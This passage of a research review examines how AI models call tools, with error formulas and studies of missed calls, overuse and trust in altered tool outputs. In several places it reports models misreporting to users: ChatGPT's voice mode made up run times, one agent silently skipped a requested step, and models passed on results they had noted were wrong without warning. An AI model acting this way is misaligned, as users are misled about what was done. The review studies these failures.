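points, which is 64 points for 32 layers and about a billion for 80 layers. The paper's introduction gives twice these numbers. In practice the limit is much lower, because the construction adds $n^3$ blank tokens to the input for a graph with $n$ points. For 64 points that is already 262,144.

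The theorem doesn't explain why the students in the experiments failed. Those students wrote out whole search records, which can be much longer than the short working in the theorem, and their puzzles had a fixed size. The students may have been too small, as the results with larger students suggest, or training may have missed weights that would have worked.

### When training did absorb the harness

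*Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, May 2026) reported the opposite result with a student of the same size, Qwen3-8B. In its harness, the model writes a plan and then solves the problem from it. During training, the student wrote its own solutions, and the method moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the original model given a plan. On four sets of competition problems, the trained student reached 69.5% without the harness and 69.1% with it, scored on eight attempts per problem. Before training, the harness had raised accuracy on a single attempt from 25.6% to 43.5%.

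This doesn't contradict the results on mathematics from Gai and colleagues, whose students also recovered most of the gain from small trees. A plan followed by a solution is a much shorter procedure than a tree of 85 calls. The harness may also account for only part of the improvement. The planner could see a reference solution in training, and ordinary reinforcement learning without any harness reached 66.6%, only about three points less. Zhao and colleagues also report each method's best score at any point in training, which makes them all look better.

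Zhao and colleagues argue that a model can learn a way of working from a harness, such as planning or checking, but not the outside information the harness supplies. Their other harness looked up similar past cases before the model chose a criminal charge. After training, the student cited a specific past case in 39 of 40 sampled answers, although its prompt contained none. They take this as evidence that it learned the pattern of reasoning. But those citations had to come from its weights, and nothing in the procedure checked that the cases were real. To predict whether training will work, they suggest removing the outside information from the harness. If most of the gain remains, the model can probably learn it.

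Training can't absorb the gains from live search, because today's share price is in neither the question nor the weights. Code execution doesn't belong in the same category, at least for arithmetic, because the numbers being multiplied determine the product. Newer models multiply 20-digit numbers correctly with reasoning, apparently without running code, so a network can take over some of an interpreter's work if it has enough tokens to write out the steps.

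## When the tool is missing, not called, or given the wrong input

Training often fails to teach a model to do its harness's work, so many systems still depend on the tool. A short formula divides such a system's error rate into errors from tool calls the model doesn't make, from wrong inputs, and from mistakes after the tool has run.

### The error rate of a system with a tool

Take a set of cases that need a tool, such as long products. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which the model calls the tool, and $e$ the network's error rate when it works alone. Let $i$ be the share of calls that contain a wrong input, and $r$ the error rate after the tool has run on a right input, for instance because the model miscopies the result. If a wrong input always leads to a wrong answer, the system's error rate is

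$$E = (1-c)\,e + c\,\bigl[\,i + (1-i)\,r\,\bigr].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model calls the tool in 95% of cases ($c = 0.95$), errs in 40% of the cases where it doesn't ($e = 0.4$), gives the tool the wrong input in 2% of calls ($i = 0.02$), and errs in 1% of the remaining calls ($r = 0.01$). The cases without a call add 0.05 × 0.4, or 2.0 percentage points, to the error rate. Wrong inputs add 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9 points, and errors after the tool has run on the right input add about 0.9. The total error rate is about 4.8%, and two fifths of it comes from the 5% of cases in which the model didn't call the tool.

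An error rate of 4.8% becomes serious in a long job. If a job has 50 such steps and the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is $(1-0.048)^{50}$, or about 9%. Finishing nine jobs out of ten without an error would require an error rate of about 0.2% per step. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that skips the calculator on one question will probably skip it on similar questions. If the harness checked results and corrected half of the errors, the chance of an error-free job would rise from 9% to about 30%.

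Raising $c$ from 0.95 to 0.99 would lower the system's error rate to 3.4%, and cutting the network's own error rate from 40% to 10% would lower the system's to 3.3%. Neither change can bring the system's rate below about 2.8%, because wrong inputs and errors after the tool call remain.

The total error rate depends on which questions the model answers without calling the tool. If it skips the tool only on easy questions, where the network alone is wrong 5% of the time, the total falls to 3.1%. If it skips the tool on questions that the network gets wrong 80% of the time, the total rises to 6.8%. So $e$ has to be the error rate on the skipped questions, which can differ a lot from the network's average error rate.

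### How well models choose when to call

Wu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this choice. They gave six open models and GPT-5.5 a web search and a calculator, with three tasks for each tool. In the search tasks, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, answered 500 questions based on what users had asked, and answered 314 short factual questions. In the calculator tasks, they solved 1,319 word problems with large numbers, computed 1,000 products of two to seven small factors, and squared 1,000 numbers with 4 to 40 digits.

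Running a model on each question both without the tool and with a forced call shows whether the tool helped. The value of the call is the difference between the two scores, $s_{\text{tool}} - s_{\text{alone}}$, and the best policy calls the tool exactly when this is positive. No model can follow that policy in practice, because it requires knowing both scores beforehand, but the policy's score is an upper limit on what the model can achieve by deciding for itself when to call the tool.

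The table shows GPT-5.5's scores. For the entities and user questions, the score is the average share of claims in an answer that another model judged correct after searching the web. For the other tasks it is the share of right answers.

| Task | No tool | Compulsory call | Own choice | Share called by choice | Best choice case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (search) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
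| User questions (search) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 32% | 0.94 |
| Short factual questions (search) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 49% | 0.76 |
| Word problems (calculator) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 29% | 0.76 |
| Products of small factors (calculator) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% | 1.00 |
| Squares of long numbers (calculator) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

On the entities, the three practical policies score almost the same, even though search made some answers much better and others much worse. GPT-5.5's own choices about when to search didn't distinguish these cases. Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is luck, because the best policy takes the higher of two scores for each entity, and GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run. Taking the higher score from two runs without search would also show an apparent gain.

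GPT-5.5 made its best choices about when to use the calculator on the long squares, where the network most needed help. It called the calculator on every one, so the network's errors never reached the user. The score of 0.81 without the calculator needs caution, because the study also gives 100% as the best call rate for this task, which can't be right if the network already solved most of the squares alone. On the word problems, a calculator turned a wrong answer into a right one in only about 4% of cases (roughly 50 problems). GPT-5.5 called it on 29% (about 380 problems) and still missed many of the calls that would have helped. The score rose one point when GPT-5.5 chose when to call the calculator and three points when calls were compulsory.

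An open Mistral model with 24 billion parameters got none of the 1,000 long squares right without a calculator, and 656 right when it had to call one. When it could choose, it called the calculator on 555 squares and got 351 of them right. It got the other 445 wrong, although the calculator would have fixed 305 of them. In the formula, $c$ is 0.555, $e$ is 1 and the error rate of the calls is 0.37, which gives a total error rate of 65%. More than two thirds of the errors came from squares where the model didn't call the calculator.

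All of these scores come from answers of at most 512 tokens. GPT-5 at its maximum reasoning setting wrote thousands of tokens to solve long multiplications, so the cap can make a model without tools look weaker than it is. Wu and colleagues also warn that the cap may understate the value of tools for models that can do more with the evidence they receive.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) also measures how often models fail to call a tool they need. Its 750 questions cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools are mock versions that return values contradicting what the model probably remembers, so a model that answers from memory should nearly always be wrong. Although the instructions told the models when to call a tool, Grok 4.3 made no valid call on 11.8% of the questions, GPT-5.4 Mini on 14.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15.6%. The highest rate among the 19 models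 in the main comparison was 28.5%.

These figures correspond to values of $c$ between about 0.72 and 0.88, well below the 0.95 in the illustration. For Grok 4.3, omitted calls account for almost seven eighths of all failures, since errors after a call affected only 1.9% of the questions. The test is small, comes from one researcher, uses artificial tools and limits each answer to 1,024 tokens. It also counts badly formed calls that the harness couldn't run as missed. It therefore shows that omitted calls are common under these conditions, but not how often they occur in commercial products, where companies train the model and the harness to work together.

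A model's answer about whether it needs help doesn't reliably predict whether it will call a tool. Wu and colleagues asked the models this question in three wordings, without mentioning the tool. The answers changed with the wording and often didn't match whether the model then called the tool. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes said it needed no help and then called the calculator. In most cases, a small classifier trained on the open models' internal values predicted the need for a tool better than the models' own answers did.

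### Calls that the model doesn't need

A model can also make the opposite mistake and call a tool for a question it could answer without one, which costs time and money and can make the answer worse. Without a search tool, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly described sky blue as a colour. With search, it read results about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed "the Sky Blues", and wrote mainly about the club. Only 58% of the claims in the new answer were correct. Forcing the model to search moved 48 of the 150 entities it already handled well alone into a lower score category, and 154 of the 350 it had handled poorly or moderately into a higher one.

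In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Python interpreter has the same effect on mathematics. They had models try school word problems eight times each without tools. They called a problem simple if the model got it right at least half of the time and complex otherwise. Then the models tried the problems again with the interpreter available.

| Model | Simple: alone | Simple: with tool | Calls per simple problem | Complex: alone | Complex: with tool |
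|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0% | 20.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% | 90.2% | 0.09 | 26.1% | 54.5% |

The interpreter usually helped on complex problems and hurt on simple ones. Zeng and colleagues attribute the losses to the extra text that needless calls put in the context. That explanation doesn't fit GLM-4.6 well. The model made only 0.09 calls per simple problem, so at most 9% of its attempts included a call, yet its accuracy fell by five points. To cause the whole drop, the calls would have had to turn more than half of those attempts from right to wrong. Some of the loss probably came from the changed instructions, which describe the tool and the format for calling it.

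The way the researchers sorted the problems also exaggerates both effects. They seem to have used the same eight attempts to classify each problem as simple or complex and to calculate its score without tools, so lucky attempts raise the scores on simple problems and unlucky ones lower the scores on complex problems. This can't explain the 11-point fall for Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores on simple problems were already almost perfect, but it may explain part of the gains on complex problems.

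Zeng and colleagues found that models' tool calls don't match their need for tools. They estimated how well a model knew each answer by running it 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on those it solved alone more than 90% of the time. Where accuracy without tools was below 20%, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call. In the error formula, skipped calls on these problems add the most error, because the network alone gets most of them wrong.

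Part of the cause lies in training. Suppose a right answer earns a reward $R$, and let $\lambda$ be the weight that training gives to cost. A call is then worth making only if

$$p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{alone}} > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C ,$$

where $p_{\text{tool}}$ and $p_{\text{alone}}$ are the chances of a right answer with and without the call, and $\Delta C$ is its extra cost. Training that rewards only right answers sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a call pays off even if it raises the chance of success from 90% to 90.01%. In one such training run, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem.

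Zeng and colleagues then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a right answer. Before the penalty, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. With the penalty, a model that has a 90% chance of success increases its expected reward by making one call only if the call raises that chance above about 92%. Rounds of calls fell by about two thirds in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 61% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems fell by about one point in the smaller model and rose by about one point in the larger. A penalty like this can still remove useful calls. The smaller model lost about four points on one competition, but the competition has few problems, so the loss may be chance.

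Other tests show less overuse. Soni included 250 questions that needed no tool, and 17 of the 19 models called one on fewer than 2% of them. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, called a tool on 78% and 98%. Soni's instructions stated when to answer directly, which may be why most models did so. In the calculator study, nothing discouraged GPT-5.5 from using the tool, and it did so on 66% of the simple products although it got 99% of them right without it. Needless calls are therefore common in some setups and rare in others, so the rate in one harness is a poor guide to the rate in another.

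### Right calculation, wrong question

A calculator correctly evaluates whatever expression it receives, even if that expression is wrong for the problem. Suppose a shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount and someone asks for the original price. A model that sends 80 × 1.2 gets 96, but the right expression, 80 ÷ 0.8, gives 100. In the formula, $i$ includes these errors, as well as digits or list items that the model miscopies into a program.

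Cheng and Cao (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested separately whether models with 1 to 32 billion parameters could write the right expression for a school word problem and whether they could calculate its value. A single score for the final answer combines these two skills. When the models had to answer directly, arithmetic was by far the bigger obstacle, and writing out the steps helped mainly with the arithmetic. A calculator should therefore remove most of the errors on problems this simple. The models were small and the problems easy, so the balance may be different in harder work.

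The calculator study gives a rough idea of how many errors remain when a model has to call the tool. Under that requirement, GPT-5.5 solved every product and every square but only 75% of the word problems. The calculator was the same for all three, so the word-problem errors had another cause, most likely that the model set up the wrong calculation or made a mistake in the reasoning around it. Some errors may also come from the test itself, because the large numbers can make a story nonsensical.

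In more complicated problems, the mistakes are harder to see. Zhang (2025), in *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling*, an undergraduate thesis at the National University of Singapore, tested DeepSeek-R1 on business problems that the model had to turn into a program for a solver, software that finds the best solution under given limits. In one example, a company makes colour printers at a profit of $200 each and black-and-white printers at $70. One team can make up to 20 colour printers a day and another up to 30 black-and-white ones, but both need a machine that can handle only 35 printers a day. Calling the two quantities $X_1$ and $X_2$, the solver has to maximise

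$$200X_1 + 70X_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad X_1 \le 20,\; X_2 \le 30,\; X_1 + X_2 \le 35 .$$

The correct answer is 20 colour and 15 black-and-white printers, for a profit of $5,050. If the model leaves out the limit on the shared machine, the solver returns 20 colour and 30 black-and-white, for a profit of $6,100. This is the best solution to the problem as the model entered it, but the factory can't carry it out.

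DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.8% of the problems in the set this example comes from and 37.0% in a set of real industrial problems. After it reviewed and rewrote its formulation and code, the scores rose to 92.3% and 50.0%. More than 65% of the errors that Zhang classified were calls to functions or properties that the solver's library doesn't have, or similar misuse of the library. A program with such an error usually stops with a message, which a harness can detect and send back to the model, but a missing limit produces no message. The thesis covers one model from early 2025, and the answer key for the easier set relied partly on GPT-4, so the scores are only approximate.

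Zhang also gave the model a tool for looking up the library's documentation. The model still made mistakes because it often skipped the lookup or misread the documentation. A tool meant to prevent wrong inputs to another tool can therefore go uncalled or be misused itself.

A model can also invent an input that it should have asked for. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that created a reminder with placeholder text instead of asking the user what the reminder should say. The harness had suggested this step. A different harness gave the agent short written lessons, including one to ask for the missing content first. In tests with two open models, such lessons fixed 22 of the 29 scenarios that the suggestions had broken.

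### When the system has no tool

If a tool isn't available, $c$ is zero and the formula reduces to $e$, the network's own error rate. GPT-OSS-120B got every long square right when it had to call a calculator and 11% right without one. A user who moves from one setting to the other could see accuracy change this much with the same model.

An administrator can disable code execution, and a harness with many tools may show the model only a few of them. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, a method called ToolNet gives an open Mistral model a list of candidate tools. In seven of the scenarios that ToolNet made worse, the agent failed in deciding whether to call a tool. In five of these, the required tool wasn't on the list, and the agent either answered without it or gave up.

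A missing tool is less dangerous if the system reports that it is missing. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes tests that withhold a function the model needs and restore it a turn later. In one scenario, a user asked to buy Tesla shares while the function for placing orders was missing. xLAM-2-8b, a small model built for tool use, wrote a call to that function anyway. When the test restored the function, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. An audit of 78 of this model's failures with withheld functions found that it had called the missing function in 92.3% of them.

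Qwen3-8B failed less visibly. A user asked it to fill up a car and start the engine, but the function for filling the tank was missing. The model started the engine and didn't mention the fuel. When the function was present but the user hadn't given the amount of fuel, the same model correctly asked for it. Żywot and colleagues report that a system without reasoning kept calling a nonexistent video-analysis tool until it ran out of turns. With reasoning switched on, it got the information through a different tool. A harness can detect a call to a missing tool, but a skipped step may show up only as an incomplete result.

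**Voice and other fast replies.** A long pause for a tool call is awkward in spoken conversation, so a voice product may have fewer tools than its text version. Business Report's *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation* (April 2026) describes a TikTok user who told ChatGPT's voice mode to time him while he ran a mile. About five seconds later he said he was back, and ChatGPT gave his time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* describes a second attempt, in which ChatGPT insisted it could keep time and made up another result, 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

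Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a known issue. In a podcast interview quoted in Futurism's *Caught Out*, he said that the voice model "doesn't have the tools to, like, start a timer". The missing tool is a simpler explanation than Business Report's description of the system as "programmed to lie", because a model without a clock can make up a time as easily as it makes up a date.

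Two clips by one user can't show how often this happens, and the product has since changed. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) reported in July that the newer voice feature can pass tasks to agents that work in the background while the user keeps talking. This avoids the long pause, so the timer case describes the system of April 2026 and may not apply to the current one.

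**Limits on cost.** A company may pay for only some of the calls a model tries to make. Wu and colleagues calculated the scores when the harness allows calls on at most a fixed share of cases and accepts them in the order they come. With no limit, GPT-OSS-120B called the calculator on 97% of the long squares and got 99% right. Its score was 84% with calls allowed on at most 80% of cases, 48% with a limit of 40%, and 30% with a limit of 20%. The formula gives similar scores of 82%, 47% and 29% if the calculator is always right and the network alone is right 11% of the time.

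Telling the model about the limit doesn't solve the problem. In another test, with web search, the models were given a price per call, a total budget and the number of calls left. Most made fewer calls as the price rose but still went over the budget. When the instructions left out the number of calls remaining, so that the models would have had to track it themselves, none kept its calls under control. Using the classifier that predicts need to allocate the calls improved many scores, usually by only a few points. On the long squares, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's score under the 80% limit from 84% to 89%.

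**Steps between calls.** Even an agent with every tool it needs does some steps without calling one, such as choosing dates, adding small numbers and deciding which result to use next. A mistake in one of these steps becomes the input to the next call. In a third example from *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, an agent correctly fetched the current time from one tool, then gave a second tool a made-up timestamp to convert. Counting calls would not have revealed the error, because the agent called both tools.

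## When the tool runs and the answer is still wrong

In the formula for a system's error rate, $r$ covers the cases in which the tool runs on the right input but the final answer is still wrong. Models can miscopy digits from the tool's output, as in the additions with code execution. They can also repeat a wrong result from a faulty tool or ignore a correct result. Sometimes the answer is right but the solution gives a program's output instead of an argument.

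### Checking a result without redoing it

Suppose a faulty interpreter multiplies 483920175364 by 729156038417 and returns 352853317978475160958788. The fifteenth digit should be 4, not 5. A model that can't do the multiplication has no correct product to compare this with. Two quick checks also miss the error, because 484 × 729 = 352,836 fits the opening digits and 4 × 7 = 28 fits the final 8. The error is in the middle of the number, where the digits are hardest to compute in a direct answer.

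But checking can be much easier than computing. A whole number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The two factors leave remainders of 7 and 8, and 7 × 8 = 56 leaves 2, so the product must also leave 2. The digits of the faulty result add up to 129, which leaves 3. A model that can't multiply the numbers reliably could still find this error with a few dozen small additions. Weak arithmetic makes wrong results harder to notice, but not impossible. Whether a wrong result reaches the user also depends on whether the model runs a check and what it writes when the check fails.

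### Altered outputs from three tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested how often models pass on wrong results from tools. They gave 14 models, most of them small or open, a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents on request). They then changed the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer.

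For the code executor, they used 300 problems that each involve one operation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The model's program ran normally, but the harness changed every number it printed. A printed number $o$ became

$$o' = s \times o \times r \quad\text{or}\quad o' = s \times o \div r, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100},$$

where $s$ is 1 or −1 and $p$ lies between 1 and 100. If the program printed 408 and $p$ was 25, the model saw 510, 326.4 or the negative of one of these. In a cruder version, $p$ ran from 101 to 10,000, so the result was at least about twice or half its true size.

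For the search tool, another model rewrote the results for 418 factual questions so that they supported a plausible wrong answer, such as that Olaf Scholz is still Germany's chancellor. For the sub-agent, the researchers replaced a main claim in each summary. One altered summary described the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

The adoption rate is the share of runs with altered content in a tool's output in which that content reaches the final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only on questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. The table gives averages over the 14 models for the plausible alterations.

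| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models could solve most of the arithmetic problems without the tool, but on those problems they still gave the tool's altered number a third of the time. GPT-5.4-nano got 93.6% right on its own but adopted altered results on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted only 8.3% of the altered outputs, and Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, adopted 4.9%.

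The effect also appears in longer tasks. In one set of 54 problems, six models had to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and calculate with it. They got more than 98% right with correct tool outputs. When the harness altered both the fact and the calculation, accuracy fell to 26.2% when a sub-agent supplied the fact and to 19.8% when a search engine did.

### Inability and deference

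A rough calculation from the averages in the code-executor test suggests that about four fifths of the altered results the models adopted were on problems they could solve alone. They adopted the altered result about half the time on problems they couldn't solve and a third of the time on the others. Inability therefore raises the rate, but it doesn't explain most of the wrong answers.

Adoption of the altered results also varied with the kind of problem. Pooled over all models, it was 13.0% for addition, 42.7% for multiplication and 57.1% for logarithms, which fits the idea that models catch errors more often when they can easily estimate the result. They adopted 56.3% of the altered results that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed, an error that is easy to spot from the problem.

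Another comparison by Yang and colleagues points more directly to deference. Six of the models received the same wrong number as the output of their own tool call, as a statement from the user, or as text under a "Context" heading. They adopted it in 40.2% of cases when it came from the tool, 1.8% when it came from the user and 3.8% when it came from the context. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because only the tool version included a tool call and instructions to use the executor, so the models had more reason to do the sum themselves in the other two. Still, the models were able to reject the wrong number, but they often accepted it when it came back from a program they had written.

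Sometimes the models noticed the problem and still gave the wrong answer. Two Qwen models whose full reasoning is visible mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they then adopted the executor's altered result. They also wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs. The conflict label includes complaints about rounding or formatting, so some of these mentions may have had nothing to do with the altered value. Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the final answers with altered content warned the user, or 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which often warned about search results.

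Nearly all the models made more calls to the executor when its results were wrong, but rerunning the program couldn't reveal the error because the harness applied the same factor each time. A model could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew, such as 4, since the harness changed every printed number.

There is a good argument for deferring to a calculator. Suppose the model alone is wrong with probability $m$ and the tool with probability $t$, independently. If exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the tool are

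$$\frac{m\,(1-t)}{t\,(1-m)} .$$

If the model's error rate is $m = 0.15$, about the average in the arithmetic test, and the tool errs once in a thousand uses, the odds are about 176 to 1 in favour of the tool when their answers differ. The odds favour the model's own answer only if the tool errs more often than the model does. The experiment made the tool wrong every time, so it penalised trusting the tool, which is sensible with a real calculator.

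This defence applies when the tool looks sound. It doesn't excuse accepting a negative sum of two positive numbers, or search results that name "11" as Germany's chancellor. Those results came from the search test's crudest alteration, and models adopted such unrelated answers in 12.6% of cases. The defence also doesn't justify hiding a conflict from the user. A working interpreter almost never misprints a number, but the program it runs can be wrong, as when a model leaves out one of a factory's production limits. Yang and colleagues altered the outputs of correct programs, so their rates don't show how often models accept the output of their own faulty programs, though in both cases the model sees only a plausible number.

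Deferring to a tool is easier to defend when the tool is search, because facts change and current results should often replace old memories. The rewriting also removed the right answer from the results, so a model saw up to five sources that agreed. But on facts that never change, models still abandoned their own correct answers in 53.9% of cases. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

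Stronger models did somewhat better in a smaller test. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 answered 90 of the search questions once without the tool and once with altered results. Their adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3% and their override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. Because the samples are small, these rates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The test didn't include the code executor, so it gives no evidence on how these models treat a wrong calculation.

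### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues also tested ways to lower adoption. In the prompts of six models, they added one of three instructions: compare tool outputs with your own knowledge and the task's limits ("compare"), check conflicting outputs with further tool calls ("verify"), or report conflicts and explain your answer ("disclose"). The table gives the adoption rate for altered outputs, with accuracy on correct outputs in brackets.

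| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Telling models to verify cut their adoption of wrong calculations by about a quarter without lowering accuracy when the tool worked. Telling them to compare had a larger effect on search and summaries, but it also made them reject some correct outputs. The effects varied widely between models. The instruction to verify lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate for the code executor by 29 points but didn't change Gemma 4 31B's. Verification could do little in this test because a second call to the executor returned the same wrong value.

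Other remedies were less effective. Labeling search results as having low reliability, together with an instruction to consider the label, reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Training three open models to prefer responses that resisted altered search results lowered adoption by at most 4.7 points, with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy on correct results. Training on examples of successful tool use raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 12 points.

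The researchers also trained linear probes on the internal values of three open models just after the executor's first output. The probes separated correct from altered outputs almost perfectly, so the models carried information that their answers didn't reflect. Pushing the internal values toward "altered" while a model wrote its answer generally reduced adoption of altered outputs. With a mild push, Qwen3-30B also gave more right answers when the output was wrong and was no less accurate when the output was correct. The strongest push made all three models less accurate even with correct outputs.

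### Right answers without a proof

A correct tool can also hide a gap in the reasoning. One competition problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried all 15 ways to form the pairs for each starting number up to some limit. It found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

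The answer is right, but ruling out solutions beyond the search's limit takes a short argument. If the smallest number is $n$, the sum of two products is at least $2n^2 + 6n + 2$, and the third product is at most $(n+4)(n+5) = n^2 + 9n + 20$. The sum can equal the third product only if $n^2 - 3n - 18 \le 0$, which means that $n$ is at most 6. A script that checks those six starting numbers then completes the proof.

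Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call this failure tool-induced myopia in *From Proof to Program* (2025), which appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They used GPT-5 to choose 1,679 competition problems for which Python helps but isn't enough. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,000 of the problems, with and without a code interpreter, and kept the rest for training.

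The interpreter raised average accuracy on final answers from 37.8% to 43.3%. The largest gain was for OpenAI's o4-mini, from 45.1% to 64.4%, or 19.3 points. The researchers then scored the reasoning in solutions whose final answer was right, in three ways:

- **Win rate.** GPT-5 read the solutions that a model wrote with and without the tool, in random order. It rated the errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra, and picked the better solution.
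- **Miss rate.** GPT-5 split a reference solution into steps and counted the share that was missing from the model's solution.
- **Step score.** A small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics judged whether each step was correct.

On average, solutions written with the interpreter did worse on all three measures. They won 47.6% of the comparisons, against 52.4% for those written without it. The miss rate rose from 46.2% to 48.8%, and the step score fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. Algebra and arithmetic errors became less common, while errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly all models.

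The differences are modest and have exceptions. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, yet GPT-5 preferred its solutions with the tool in 58.6% of comparisons. Solutions from o4-mini with and without the tool were about level. These were also the two models whose accuracy improved most. The paper's abstract reports that solutions without tools win "up to 41.5% more often", which is the relative difference for GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions won 58.6% of comparisons without the tool and 41.4% with it.

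In most models, scores got worse as the number of tool calls grew from at most three to twelve or more. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take this as a sign that heavier tool use weakens reasoning. But harder problems would produce a similar pattern, because they probably need more calls and longer arguments, and the study doesn't hold difficulty constant. It found no significant link between longer or more complex programs and more missing steps.

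The scores also have weaknesses. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The miss rate penalises valid proofs that take a different approach from the reference solution. The step score can miss places where a program's output replaces an argument, because each remaining step may be correct. GPT-4.1-mini's solutions also got a step score of 93.0%, compared with 57.5% for the much stronger GPT-5, which suggests that the step score works poorly on long, complex reasoning.

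There is also a selection effect. Because the models solved more problems with the tool, the right answers scored with it probably include answers to harder problems. This could raise the miss rate and lower the step score even if the tool didn't harm the reasoning on any given problem. Win rates should be less affected, because they compare two solutions to the same problem.

The best direct evidence comes from a manual check. The researchers examined the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, all with correct final answers, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. This supports using the scores to find bad cases, but it doesn't show how common the failure is in ordinary solutions.

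The study tested two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results only as "helpful hints" and derive the solution by mathematics. GPT-5 preferred the resulting solutions to the ordinary tool solutions in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the score without a tool. The second trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same results, one well argued and one that leaned on the tool. After training, its solutions won 58.2% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, the miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points. However, the step score, one of the study's measures of reasoning, fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

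### The cost of the calling procedure

Tool calls require the model to follow a format, decide when to stop and carry results from one message to the next. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call the accuracy lost to these demands the "tool-use tax". They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on school word problems, most of them with added sentences that were on topic but irrelevant to the solution. They added the calling procedure in stages and measured accuracy at each stage.

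| Configuration | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no tool | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-call style of prompt, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calls to a dummy calculator with no useful output | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Calls to a working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the format lowered the score by 4.0 points, the calling procedure lowered it by another 37.9 and the working calculator raised it by 27.8, so the tool's total effect was a loss of 14.1 points. Up to 95% of the problems that the model got right only once the calculator worked could also be solved by the same model through written reasoning, so the calculator mostly made up for losses that the procedure had caused.

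The effects of the procedure and the calculator are not clearly separated. A model that requests a calculation and gets nothing useful back may fail because it lacks the result, not because the procedure interfered with its reasoning. That would overstate both the harm from the procedure and the gain from the calculator. The net loss is large for all three models and doesn't depend on how the two effects are separated.

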